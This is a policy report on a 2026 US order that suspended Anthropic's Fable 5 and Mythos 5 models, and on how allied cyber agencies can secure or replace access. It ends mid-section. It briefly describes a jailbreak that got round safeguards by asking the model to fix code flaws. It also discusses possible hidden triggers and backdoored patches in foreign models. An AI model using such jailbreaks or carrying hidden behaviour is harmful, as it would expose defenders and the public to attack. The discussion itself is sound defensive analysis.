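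At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the company needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*. It couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

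Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain how that might happen. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws.

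In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The government doesn't appear to have published the assessment behind this order, so most of what outsiders know about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic.

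On 18 June, members of the House asked the department for the legal authority and factual basis for the order. Within a week of the order, more than 100 senior American and allied security experts had called for its withdrawal in an open letter, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government.

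In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. A person familiar with the letter told Reuters that the list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 again at an approved American company, but not at ANSSI. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

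The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but stops more coding requests that are harmless. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.

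### Who lost access and who got it back

| User | Before the order | After the order | Access returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Fable 5, for three days | Lost it | From 1 July |
| Over 100 approved US organisations | Mythos 5 | Lost it | From 26 June |
| AISI | Evaluating Anthropic's models | Reportedly lost access during the work | Date not public |
| ENISA | An invitation to Glasswing | Lost the invitation | By 10 September |
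| Parts of the NSA | Mythos 5 | Reportedly lost it | Date not public |
| Cisco and Dragos | Mythos Preview | Kept it | Not applicable |

Foreign partners did not regain access immediately when the controls ended. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners, American and foreign, though no published order required it to wait. The next day a Commission spokesperson said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

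ENISA had never been able to use Mythos before the order, although some reports list it among the organisations that lost the model. An ENISA official confirmed in early June that the agency had not had access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA learned on the day of the order that it would no longer get access. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that it was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, which was 90 days after the order and 72 days after the order ended. The US government may not have caused all of the delay, because Techzine describes months of wrangling over the nature and scope of the access. The only condition made public is that ENISA may use the model only for defence.

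Britain lost more than ENISA did because the UK's AISI had already started work. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems*, the order cut off the other four Five Eyes countries without warning, and AISI lost access to systems it was evaluating. Nobody has published when AISI regained access.

The order seems not to have covered the older Mythos Preview. Lutnick's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the American companies Cisco and Dragos confirmed that they still had Preview. Anthropic did not make its partners' position clear. It wrote only that "all other Anthropic models" would remain unaffected, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*, and it declined to comment to Bloomberg, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. No foreign organisation has publicly confirmed that it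 kept Preview. It is also unclear why Anthropic couldn't offer Preview to ENISA while the newer version was off limits.

### Why parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

Two unnamed people told DiMolfetta that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5, although an order about foreign nationals had no obvious reason to affect an American intelligence agency. One said some analysts had received notice on a Friday. The other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

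The only public explanation comes from another unnamed official, cited by The Economist's defence editor in a social media post. The official said the NSA's red teams could use Mythos only through Project Glasswing, so they had no separate right to Mythos 5 when Anthropic withdrew it from Glasswing's members. The order, which was meant to protect American security, therefore apparently interrupted the red teams' search for weaknesses in the government's own systems.

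This account is thinly sourced, and nobody has published whether the NSA was on the list of 26 June. The account is still plausible, because Anthropic had cut off everyone's access and the government then restored it for named users. A separate contract might have helped, but the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A domestic agency should therefore find out whether it has its own agreement with the developer or depends on a programme that an order aimed at someone else could close.

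### How the United States can restrict a hosted model

A foreign user of a hosted model only sends it text and gets text back. The main legal question about the June order is whether that exchange is an export.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice requiring one company to get a licence for particular exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Their advantage is speed. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler confirmed that the June letter had no such review and said it didn't need one.

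Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the letter relied on. One lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give the fear of diversion a factual basis, but calls a licence requirement for every foreigner worldwide unprecedented. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the House members asked whether the department had completed the consultation and public notice they believe the 2018 act requires.

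Neither power settles whether access is an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

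The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing, because the department has also said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress in June, would give the department explicit power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers think the department lacks that power now.

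Legion LegalTech's suit might have produced an answer, but the department lifted the order a week later. Even a ruling against the government would protect a foreign agency less than it seems, because a company facing criminal penalties will probably switch the model off first and object afterwards, as Anthropic did.

| Means | Effect on a hosted model | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | One developer needs a licence to serve foreigners | Used on 12 June |
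| List of exempt users | The government names who may use the model without a licence | Used on 26 June |
| Individual licence | The government approves one foreign customer, possibly with conditions | Available under the June order; none publicly known |
| Published export control | Every developer whose model passes a technical threshold needs a licence | Possible |
| Sanctions | The developer may not serve named countries or people | Used for some cloud services to Russia; possible for a model |
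| Procurement ban | The government's own agencies may not buy the product | Used against Anthropic; does not bind foreign agencies |
| Informal request | The developer limits a release without an order | Used with OpenAI in June |

With a published control, allies would at least know in advance which models it covered. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could use a temporary category in its control list for this once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Sanctions fit less well because the law behind them exempts "informational materials", and Legion LegalTech has argued that Fable 5's output qualifies for that exemption.

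Informal requests may be the hardest restriction for an ally to contest. On the day Lutnick released Mythos 5 to the approved list, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, which it called a "short-term step". Under the executive order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose the first users. Kessler told the House committee that companies which don't take this route now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". This gives developers good reason to agree to a request, and a foreign agency that loses access as a result has no order to challenge in court.

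### The case for government control

A government has good reason to want a say in who uses a model that can break into well-protected networks. The developer profits from selling it, and the victims of an attack may never have been its customers. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it follows a clear process set out in law. The company expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock many harmful abilities at once. The fear of diversion also had some basis, since at least one unauthorised group had already gained access to Mythos.

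On 12 June, officials also could not be sure how much of Mythos 5's capability Amazon's technique unlocked. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If the technique had unlocked all of that capability, keeping it from so many people would have been well worth a few days' delay.

That is a stronger reason for a short pause than for 18 days of controls. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for the government to check, and no official seems to have disputed it publicly. If the claim is right, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same help from Kimi K2.7.

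The order was also poorly targeted. Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, the public model, but vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 as well. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* objects that the order sorted users by nationality instead of by the threat they posed. It denied access to a French or British defender protecting a power grid but not to an American criminal.

The order did give the government leverage. If Anthropic did dismiss Amazon's warning, the shutdown made the company take it seriously, since it fixed the problem and made several promises within 18 days. But restricting only Fable 5 would also have hurt the company's sales, and the defenders could have kept working.

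### The allies' objection

The German Marshall Fund argues that such tools transform defence "only if access to these capabilities remains reliable and uninterrupted". Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands made the same point in June, and that some called access to frontier models "critical infrastructure". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls instead of having them imposed. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the lifting of the order the latest in a series of reversals.

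A defence is less valuable if access to it can be cut off overnight, but the June events don't show that it is worthless. No allied agency is publicly known to have lost a tool it depended on for daily work. Mythos 5 was three days old, ENISA had never used it, and Anthropic's other models kept running. Axios wrote that the loss had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, which goes further than the public evidence.

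Repairs also stay in place after access to the model ends. If a model finds the docbadge flaw in May and the volunteers fix it in June, the hospitals stay protected even if the agency loses access to the model in July. An agency can therefore search code in bursts with a supplier it doesn't fully trust. The allies' argument is much stronger for work that can't wait, such as analysing malware during an attack.

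Close allies had no influence over the decision and received no warning or exemption. When the government began to restore access, its list included only American organisations. Axios notes that the department can withdraw access again when it sees fit, and allies should expect the same order of priority if it does.

### Losing the model halfway through a scan

Suppose our tester's agency in Paris is using a hosted American model to search 60 open-source libraries that run in government portals. An order like the one in June reaches the developer at 11:21 on a Friday night, Paris time. By 12:51 a.m. the model has stopped responding, and unless the system alerts someone, the staff find out on Monday.

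By then the model had finished 30 libraries, was partway through 6 and had not started on 24. It had produced 40 reports from the finished libraries. Staff had confirmed 12 of the reports, rejected 4 and not yet examined the other 24.

The search stops, and so does any sorting of reports or drafting of patches that relied on the same model. The agency still has its laboratory, the saved reports and the 12 confirmed flaws, and the deadlines it agreed with maintainers still apply. Checking the 24 waiting reports takes 96 hours at four hours per report, and four staff have 120 hours a week between them, so losing the model does the agency little harm in the first week.

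After that, the agency needs another model and must measure how much weaker it is. If three-quarters of the waiting reports are real, as with those the staff had already checked, the first 30 libraries contain 30 known flaws. The staff can run the substitute on the unpatched versions of those libraries. If it finds 12 of the 30 flaws, it will probably find about 12 of the 30 that the first model would have found in the remaining libraries. The agency should mark the remaining libraries for another search later. The substitute may also find flaws that the first model would have missed.

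The order of the search also matters. An agency that searches its 60 libraries one at a time, starting with the most exposed, will have complete results for 30 of them if it loses access to the model halfway through. If it searches all 60 at once, it might not have finished any.

Most of the other preparation is routine. The agency should copy every report, test file and log to its own machines each night, because a future order might close its account as well as cut off the model. It should approve a second model for each kind of code in advance, since deciding whether a new supplier may see the code for the tax authority's portal could take weeks.

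The agency also needs to know everywhere it uses the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, recommends listing every tool that calls a restricted model, directly or through another supplier, and recording when access stopped and what replaced it. A cyber agency's list should include security products with the model built in.

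The same guide advises checking what software does when a model is unavailable, which matters even more in a search for flaws. Some systems switch to another model automatically. If the agency's system did so at 12:51, a weaker model might search the remaining 30 libraries over the weekend and report few flaws, and on Monday the staff might conclude that the code had few. The system should stop when the model changes and record in every report which model produced it.

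The restored model may also behave differently. Fable 5 returned with a classifier that blocks ordinary debugging work more often, and an agency's test scripts could trigger a classifier like that. Before resuming the scan, the staff should give the model a few of the libraries it had already searched and check whether it still finds the known flaws.

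## How allies can depend less on a foreign developer

An agency that loses one model can switch to another, but if American companies supply both, a US government order could cut off access to both. Allied governments can reduce that risk by signing contracts with several US developers, running an open-weight model on their own computers, building a domestic or European model, or pooling their access through a body such as ENISA or NATO.

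| Option | Capability | Cost | Delay | Who could still cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several US developers | The best available | A token bill and a round of vetting for each | Days to months | The US government, possibly all at once |
| Open-weight model at home | About 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tests | Roughly $0.9 million a year for a small system | Months to set up | Nobody, for the copy the agency holds; the developer, for later versions |
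| Domestic or European model | Unknown for cyber work, probably weaker | Up to hundreds of billions of euros to reach the frontier | Years | Foreign chip suppliers |
| Pooled access | That of whichever model the pool obtains | Shared | Five months in ENISA's case | The US government, if the model is American |

None of these gives an ally today's best model without American permission, so most agencies will want to combine two of them.

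### Contracts with several American developers

ENISA has access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Having several possible suppliers helped the EU in negotiations. In May, while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos, OpenAI was in talks to give the Commission its own model, and IAPP described Anthropic's competitors as presenting themselves as alternatives. A contract with a second developer also protects an agency if one company raises its prices, changes its rules or gets into a dispute with the US government.

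It protects less well against the US government, whose interventions in late June kept both Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models from most allies.

Suppose an agency has a 10% chance each year of losing access to any one American developer. If it had contracts with two and the losses were independent, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 1%. If half of the risk came from orders covering every American developer, the chance would be about 5%. The second contract would then halve the agency's risk of having no American model, rather than cut it by nine-tenths. The contract is still worth having, because an agency that pays by the token spends little on a supplier it rarely uses.

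### The EU's action plan

Three days after the June order, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Sovereignty here means a state can keep defending its systems without permission from another state or a foreign company. On 7 July the Commission set out what it would do in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

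Its main measure on access is a Blueprint, a guidance document on how developers can give European organisations access to their most capable cyber models. The Blueprint should set criteria for each kind of applicant, such as national authorities, infrastructure operators and researchers, along with security conditions for using the models. It should also give European organisations early notice of planned trusted access programmes.

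The Commission also wants the Blueprint to cover what the EU does when a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model. After June, that part may be the most useful to a cyber agency, provided it specifies a substitute model and where to run it.

The Blueprint will place no new obligations on developers, and the plan as a whole has no legal force, The Record noted. Under the AI Act, the Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. But it can't use these powers to make a company supply a model for defence, and having a model withdrawn would leave European defenders with fewer models.

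The plan has nine key actions, five of them due in the last quarter of 2026.

| Action | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| A European capacity to evaluate AI models, including for cybersecurity | Commission | 2027 |
| Blueprint for access | Commission and ENISA | End of 2026 |
| Secure platform for testing AI in cyber defence | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | End of 2026 |
| Guidance on AI-powered threats and on using AI safely | ENISA | From the third quarter of 2026 |
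| Updated practices for handling vulnerabilities | Commission, member states, ENISA and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Pilot campaign to secure critical open-source software | ENISA | End of 2026 |
| Competition to develop AI that helps repair flaws | Commission, with ENISA's help | End of 2026 |
| Public computing power for running AI models in cyber defence | Commission and member states | No date |
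| Training modules for security staff | Commission, member states and industry | End of 2026 |

ENISA has a part in most of these. It will help write the Blueprint, decide who may use the testing platform, and combine the results. It must also prepare the EU's vulnerability database and the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting platform to handle more flaws. The open-source campaign will match projects with sponsors who lend them skilled people, AI models or tools, so docbadge's three volunteers might get another person to help. The plan includes no separate budget for this work, although ENISA's July paper had warned that the agency might need more capacity to handle a wave of new flaws.

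EU member states have to apply existing security laws, chiefly the NIS2 Directive, which covers 18 critical sectors such as energy, health and transport. The European Commission also expects them to update their national policies for disclosing flaws that attackers exploit with AI. It encourages them to use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security firms, for scanning and simulated attacks. A national agency could start these tasks without an American company's approval.

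The plan provides much less money than its ambitions require. The Commission counts €200 million from two programmes for AI-based cybersecurity research by the end of the current EU budget in 2027. Cyber and AI companies can also compete for part of a €100 million investment in defence start-ups. The Commission estimates that European frontier models would cost hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. Even if they cost only €200 billion, the research money would cover a thousandth of that. The Commission sets aside nothing for buying access to existing models and promises only to explore options such as joint procurement.

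### Progress since July

ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, but through separate talks with Anthropic. The testing platform was still under construction in October, and a late-November copy of the European Commission's *EU Action Plan Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* page described both the platform and the Blueprint as future work. The page may be out of date, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published the Blueprint, and the deadline is three weeks away.

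Allies outside the EU have a reason to read the Blueprint once it is published, because Virkkunen described it in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* as a basis for cooperation with international partners. Canada or Japan could then present developers with the same criteria as the EU, which would be harder for a company to ignore than a separate list from each government.

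### Pooled access

Participants in the testing platform will share practice networks but use their own tools, pay their own costs and bring their own access keys for the models. So an agency without a contract for Mythos still won't be able to try it there. NATO's arrangement with OpenAI is also limited, since it serves the alliance's institutions and leaves national networks to the member states.

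Several national agencies could pool their access by sharing one contract with a developer. Small countries would gain most, because a developer has more reason to negotiate with 27 governments together than with one of the smallest, and would need to vet only one organisation's security. A joint contract might also make the US government more reluctant to cut off access, since doing so would offend every member.

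The disadvantage of a pool is that every member would lose the model at the same time. Members would also have to agree on who sees the logs, which would be difficult when some of their cyber agencies are part of intelligence services. A pool could avoid most of these problems by giving each country a separate account under the joint contract. This would lose some of the benefit of sharing findings, but a country could still share a flaw in the usual way.

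### ENISA's forecast and the latest tests

ENISA said in a July paper that open-weight models might match the frontier models within 9 to 12 months. Its staff drafted the paper between early May and mid-June, so this could happen between February and July 2027, depending on the starting date used.

An open-weight model reached that level sooner. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new practice networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published the weights about five months after Mythos 5 appeared, and only four months after AISI and CAISI had found the previous version, Kimi K3, well below the best models.

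The frontier has since moved. By November, Anthropic had Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a network with no planted weaknesses. AISI thinks the four-to-seven-month gap it measured in July between open-weight and frontier models has broadly held. In July's comparison, GLM-5.2, from June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests.

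ENISA was therefore too cautious about how soon open models would reach the level that alarmed governments in spring. But an agency that relies only on open models should expect to stay about half a year behind, which is a long time given how fast attack results improved in 2026.

AISI's practice networks also test how well models break into systems more than how well they find new flaws in source code. Echo's comparison did test the search for flaws, and GLM-5.3 was the least reliable of the three models at judging what an attacker could exploit. Skilled staff can make up for some of this weakness. ENISA expected existing models to give comparable results when experts use them, and the British hackathon results suggested the same.

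For a cyber agency, Kimi K3.1 Pro has one advantage over the American models. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that it refused none of AISI's tasks and that AISI didn't have to modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42. An agency can use such a model without applying for a permissive version or sharing its logs with a company, but so can criminals.

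### What it costs to run a model at home

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few organisations can run a large one. Mistral Large 4, a French model released in October, has a trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each takes about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, roughly the capacity of a server with eight high-end AI chips.

Suppose an agency buys two such servers for $400,000 each and uses them for four years, at a cost of $200,000 a year. It also spends $600,000 a year on four engineers and $100,000 a year on electricity and space, for an annual total of $900,000. A hosted American model might cost $3.76 per million tokens after discounts (third row of the earlier table of assumed prices). At that price, running its own system would be cheaper only if the agency used more than about 240 billion tokens a year.

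A small agency might use a tenth of that, and would then pay about ten times as much per token for its independence. Ten small agencies that shared the system would break even. This makes the action on public computing power in the Commission's plan important, even though it is undated and near the end of the list. If member states could run open-weight models on the EU's AI Factories, its publicly funded supercomputing centres, they would have shared computing power that an American order could not cut off.

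Until that exists, an agency can rent servers from a European cloud company and pay only for the hours it needs. It should still install the model, test it on known flaws and practise using it before an emergency, because learning to run it after a cut-off would take weeks.

### Whether an agency can use Chinese models safely

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The EU is testing them but hasn't adopted them. ENISA's executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, told Politico in October that the agency was trying "a couple". The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, is comparing Chinese, American and European systems on its own secure computers. The Commission does not plan to use the Chinese ones in its daily work. According to Stanciuc, an official said that safety and security were not the main focus of the centre's tests, so agencies may not learn from them whether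 the models are safe.

Spying through the model is the easiest risk to control. A downloaded model is a file of numbers and can't contact anyone by itself, although the software that runs it and any tools it controls can. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) therefore stresses that local use still requires testing, access controls and oversight. On an isolated network, even a malicious model couldn't send the tax authority's code to anyone outside.

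The agency should also download the model directly from its developer. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, warns that thousands of copies with their safeguards removed are already circulating. The agency doesn't know who made these copies, and they could contain other changes. It has little reason to use one when the original Kimi K3.1 Pro can do the work with its safeguards in place.

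Hidden behaviour is much harder to rule out. A developer could train a model to overlook flaws in a particular product, or to write patches that leave a way in. Nobody has publicly shown that Kimi or GLM does this. But in November 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accident of training. A deliberate trigger could be far more specific, and an agency that didn't know the trigger would probably never set it off in a test.

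Researchers have found more evidence of political influence in Chinese models. Lingua Sinica reported that the China Media Project found developers who built on these models struggled to remove official messaging. EU DisinfoLab's *Can European software built on cheap Chinese AI models be trusted?* describes a report for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency that raises similar concerns. Such messaging matters little when a model looks for bugs such as a missing length check, but it matters a good deal if an analyst asks the model who was behind an attack that looks Chinese.

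An agency can use a Chinese model fairly safely as an additional tool for finding software flaws. Staff reproduce every flaw it reports, so false reports can waste their time but are unlikely to mislead them. Another model or a person may still find flaws it withholds. Using the model becomes dangerous when the agency has no other way to find flaws, because nobody would notice the ones it withheld, or when staff install its patches without reading them closely.

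Küsters objects in *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models* that Europe's choice of partner will decide fundamental questions of security policy. This is a strong argument against relying on future Chinese models, because Moonshot or the Chinese government could stop publishing weights at any time. It is a weaker argument against using a copy that an agency already holds, because neither can take it back.

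### A European model

Mistral presented Large 4 as the strongest open-weight model built outside China. The same week, Politico reported that a large German technology firm had dropped Mistral for Chinese open models. No government institute appears to have published a test of Large 4's cyber capabilities, so an agency would have to run its own.

The Commission has also chosen a consortium called EUROPA to build an open-source frontier model that works in all 24 official EU languages, and has given it time on European supercomputers. The Commission is preparing a European Frontier AI Initiative with France and Germany for longer-term research. Neither project is likely to give a cyber agency a substitute for Mythos soon.

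ENISA suggests that European authorities could help train defensive models with the incident reports, malware samples and records of past flaws they hold. An agency could use this data to improve an existing open-weight model, at a tiny fraction of the cost of building a new one. ENISA adds that the data could give Europe leverage when it buys from foreign developers, because they would like to have it too. The authorities would first need to remove records of unfixed flaws, because a model may repeat its training data.

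### What other allies have chosen

Britain has concentrated on measurement. AISI tests American and Chinese models on the same practice networks, and any ally can use its results to judge how much capability it would lose by switching. AISI also coordinates an international network of government AI testers. In 2025 the government announced a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support domestic companies, but the unit's task is much broader than cyber defence.

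Canada, Japan and South Korea have also funded domestic AI in general. Canada committed up to C$2 billion in 2024, mainly for computing power. Japan has subsidised computing for domestic model developers since 2024 through its GENIAC programme. In 2025 South Korea picked five teams to build national models that would reach 95% of the performance of leading foreign ones. A model that met that target on general tests could still be much weaker at finding security flaws, where the best models have pulled ahead quickly.

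All three countries also have organisations in Glasswing, according to the Financial Times's list. None of their governments is publicly known to have a plan for replacing an American model in cyber defence. The EU's action plan is therefore unusual in preparing for a model's withdrawal, though the preparations are unfinished.

### The case against self-reliance

Money spent on self-reliance could protect more people if spent elsewhere. In a European Parliament debate on alternatives to Mythos, the Czech member Jaroslava Pokorná Jermanová wanted the money to go to testing, practical exercises and protecting infrastructure, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. Repair capacity already limits how many flaws get fixed, so a country that spent its budget on a national model might find more flaws without fixing any more.

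In the same debate, the Italian member Brando Benifei said that Europe needed "equivalent firepower" to Mythos. The Commission argues that the cost to Europe of not building its own frontier models may be even larger and will grow every year. It gives no figures for this cost and bases its argument mostly on the whole economy's need for AI. For cyber defence alone, duplication is expensive only when countries train their own models. If each of the 27 EU members ran an open-weight model on the assumptions above, together they would spend about $24 million a year.

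The second objection is that weaker models leave countries less safe. How much less depends on the attacker. A criminal group will probably use the same open-weight models as the agency, so an agency that starts searching for flaws as soon as the weights appear can keep pace with it. A foreign intelligence service may have a better model, and an agency half a year behind would miss flaws that the service could find. Defenders of self-reliance reply that an agency can use the American model while it is available and keep the weaker one in reserve. That option isn't open to a country that gives up American models on principle.

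Finally, if more countries have capable models, more attackers could get them too. Open weights are the greatest concern, because a developer can't recall them. If EUROPA built an open model at the frontier, any criminal group could download a model that the EU had funded.

Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in the summer that freely available models were very useful for attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since strengthened that argument. A European model no better than Kimi would give attackers little they don't already have, and running a copy of Kimi inside ANSSI gives them nothing. The objection still applies to a European model that overtook the Chinese ones. The EU could address this by giving the weights to national cyber agencies first and publishing them after a delay, but it would then have to decide which agencies and countries to trust, as Anthropic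 did with Mythos.

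## Measuring whether access makes software safer

A government that pays for a vulnerability-finding model, whether American or its own, needs to know whether the model has made software safer. Developers usually report the number of flaws their models have found, which is a poor measure of safety. The most careful evidence so far is Mosk's November study, which compared firms that got Mythos Preview early through Project Glasswing with firms that could not get it.

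### Why the number of flaws found misleads

A total can combine three kinds of finding that Pesoli and colleagues distinguish: candidate reports, which are only possible flaws flagged by a model; accepted vulnerabilities, which the maintainer has confirmed; and exploitable vulnerabilities, which an attacker has a believable way to use. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings in May. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) could match only 126 of them to published CVEs. The normal delay before disclosure explains some of the gap, but Garrity also counted more than 150 findings that had passed the publication deadline in Anthropic's own policy.

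The price of a flaw depends just as much on what one counts. Pesoli and colleagues add up all the work and divide it by the number of reports that turn out to be real:

cost per accepted flaw = (searching + checking + preparing fixes + maintainers' time) ÷ (reports × share that are real)

Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports for $30,000 in tokens, and 200 of them describe real flaws. Reviewing each report takes an hour, which costs $50,000 at $50 an hour. At the same rate, preparing fixes for the real flaws takes four hours each and costs $40,000, and the maintainers spend two hours on each, worth $20,000. The total is $140,000, or $700 per real flaw, compared with $30 in tokens per report. If the maintainers release fixes for only half of the flaws, each released fix costs $1,400.

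The count can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. It rises if a vendor releases a carelessly written new version and falls if the agency stops looking. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a more useful figure. It fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April, according to Pesoli and colleagues.

### Better measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | Common mistake |
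|---|---|---|
| Share confirmed | Flaws that maintainers accept, divided by all the model's reports | Leaving out reports that staff rejected first |
| Time to fix | Share of reported flaws with a fix within 90 days | Averaging only the flaws that have a fix |
| Systems patched | Share of installations running the fixed version 30 days after its release | Treating the release of a fix as the end of the problem |
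| Exploited before disclosure | Flaws that attackers were already using at publication, as a number and a share | Reporting only the share |
| Exploited after disclosure | Flaws that attackers began using within 90 days of publication, as a number and a share | Counting before the 90 days are over |

The 95% confirmation rate in the ENISA and CERT-EU review illustrates the first mistake because it excludes any reports the agencies had already dropped. The second can be just as misleading. If maintainers fix five of ten reported flaws after 20 days each, the average time to fix is an excellent 20 days, even if the other five are never fixed.

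The docbadge volunteers released their fix on day 40, but the hospitals took months to install it. An agency that measured only the time to fix would have missed most of the period when the hospitals were vulnerable.

If attackers exploit a flaw before it is disclosed, they found it first, and the agency may need to search more. If they exploit it only after disclosure, they used the announcement or the patch before users had updated, a problem that faster patching will help with but more searching won't.

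### How Mosk compared firms with and without access

Mosk counted published flaws in each firm's products, regardless of who found them. The thirteen firms with access were Glasswing's twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compared them with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda, because Anthropic barred those firms from its models throughout the study period. The data came from the official CVE list and the American and Chinese national vulnerability databases. Mosk used CISA's and VulnCheck's catalogues to see which flaws attackers had exploited.

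The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in disclosures at the Chinese firms from the change at the firms with access, comparing the six months before April 2026 with the six months from April. The result is the effect of access, provided that disclosures in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same percentage rate. Nobody can test that assumption directly, but Mosk found no significant divergence between the groups before the firms got access, and no effect when repeating the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier. Adding nine Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, to the comparison group hardly changed the estimate, because they contributed only ten flaws.

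### What changed at the firms with access

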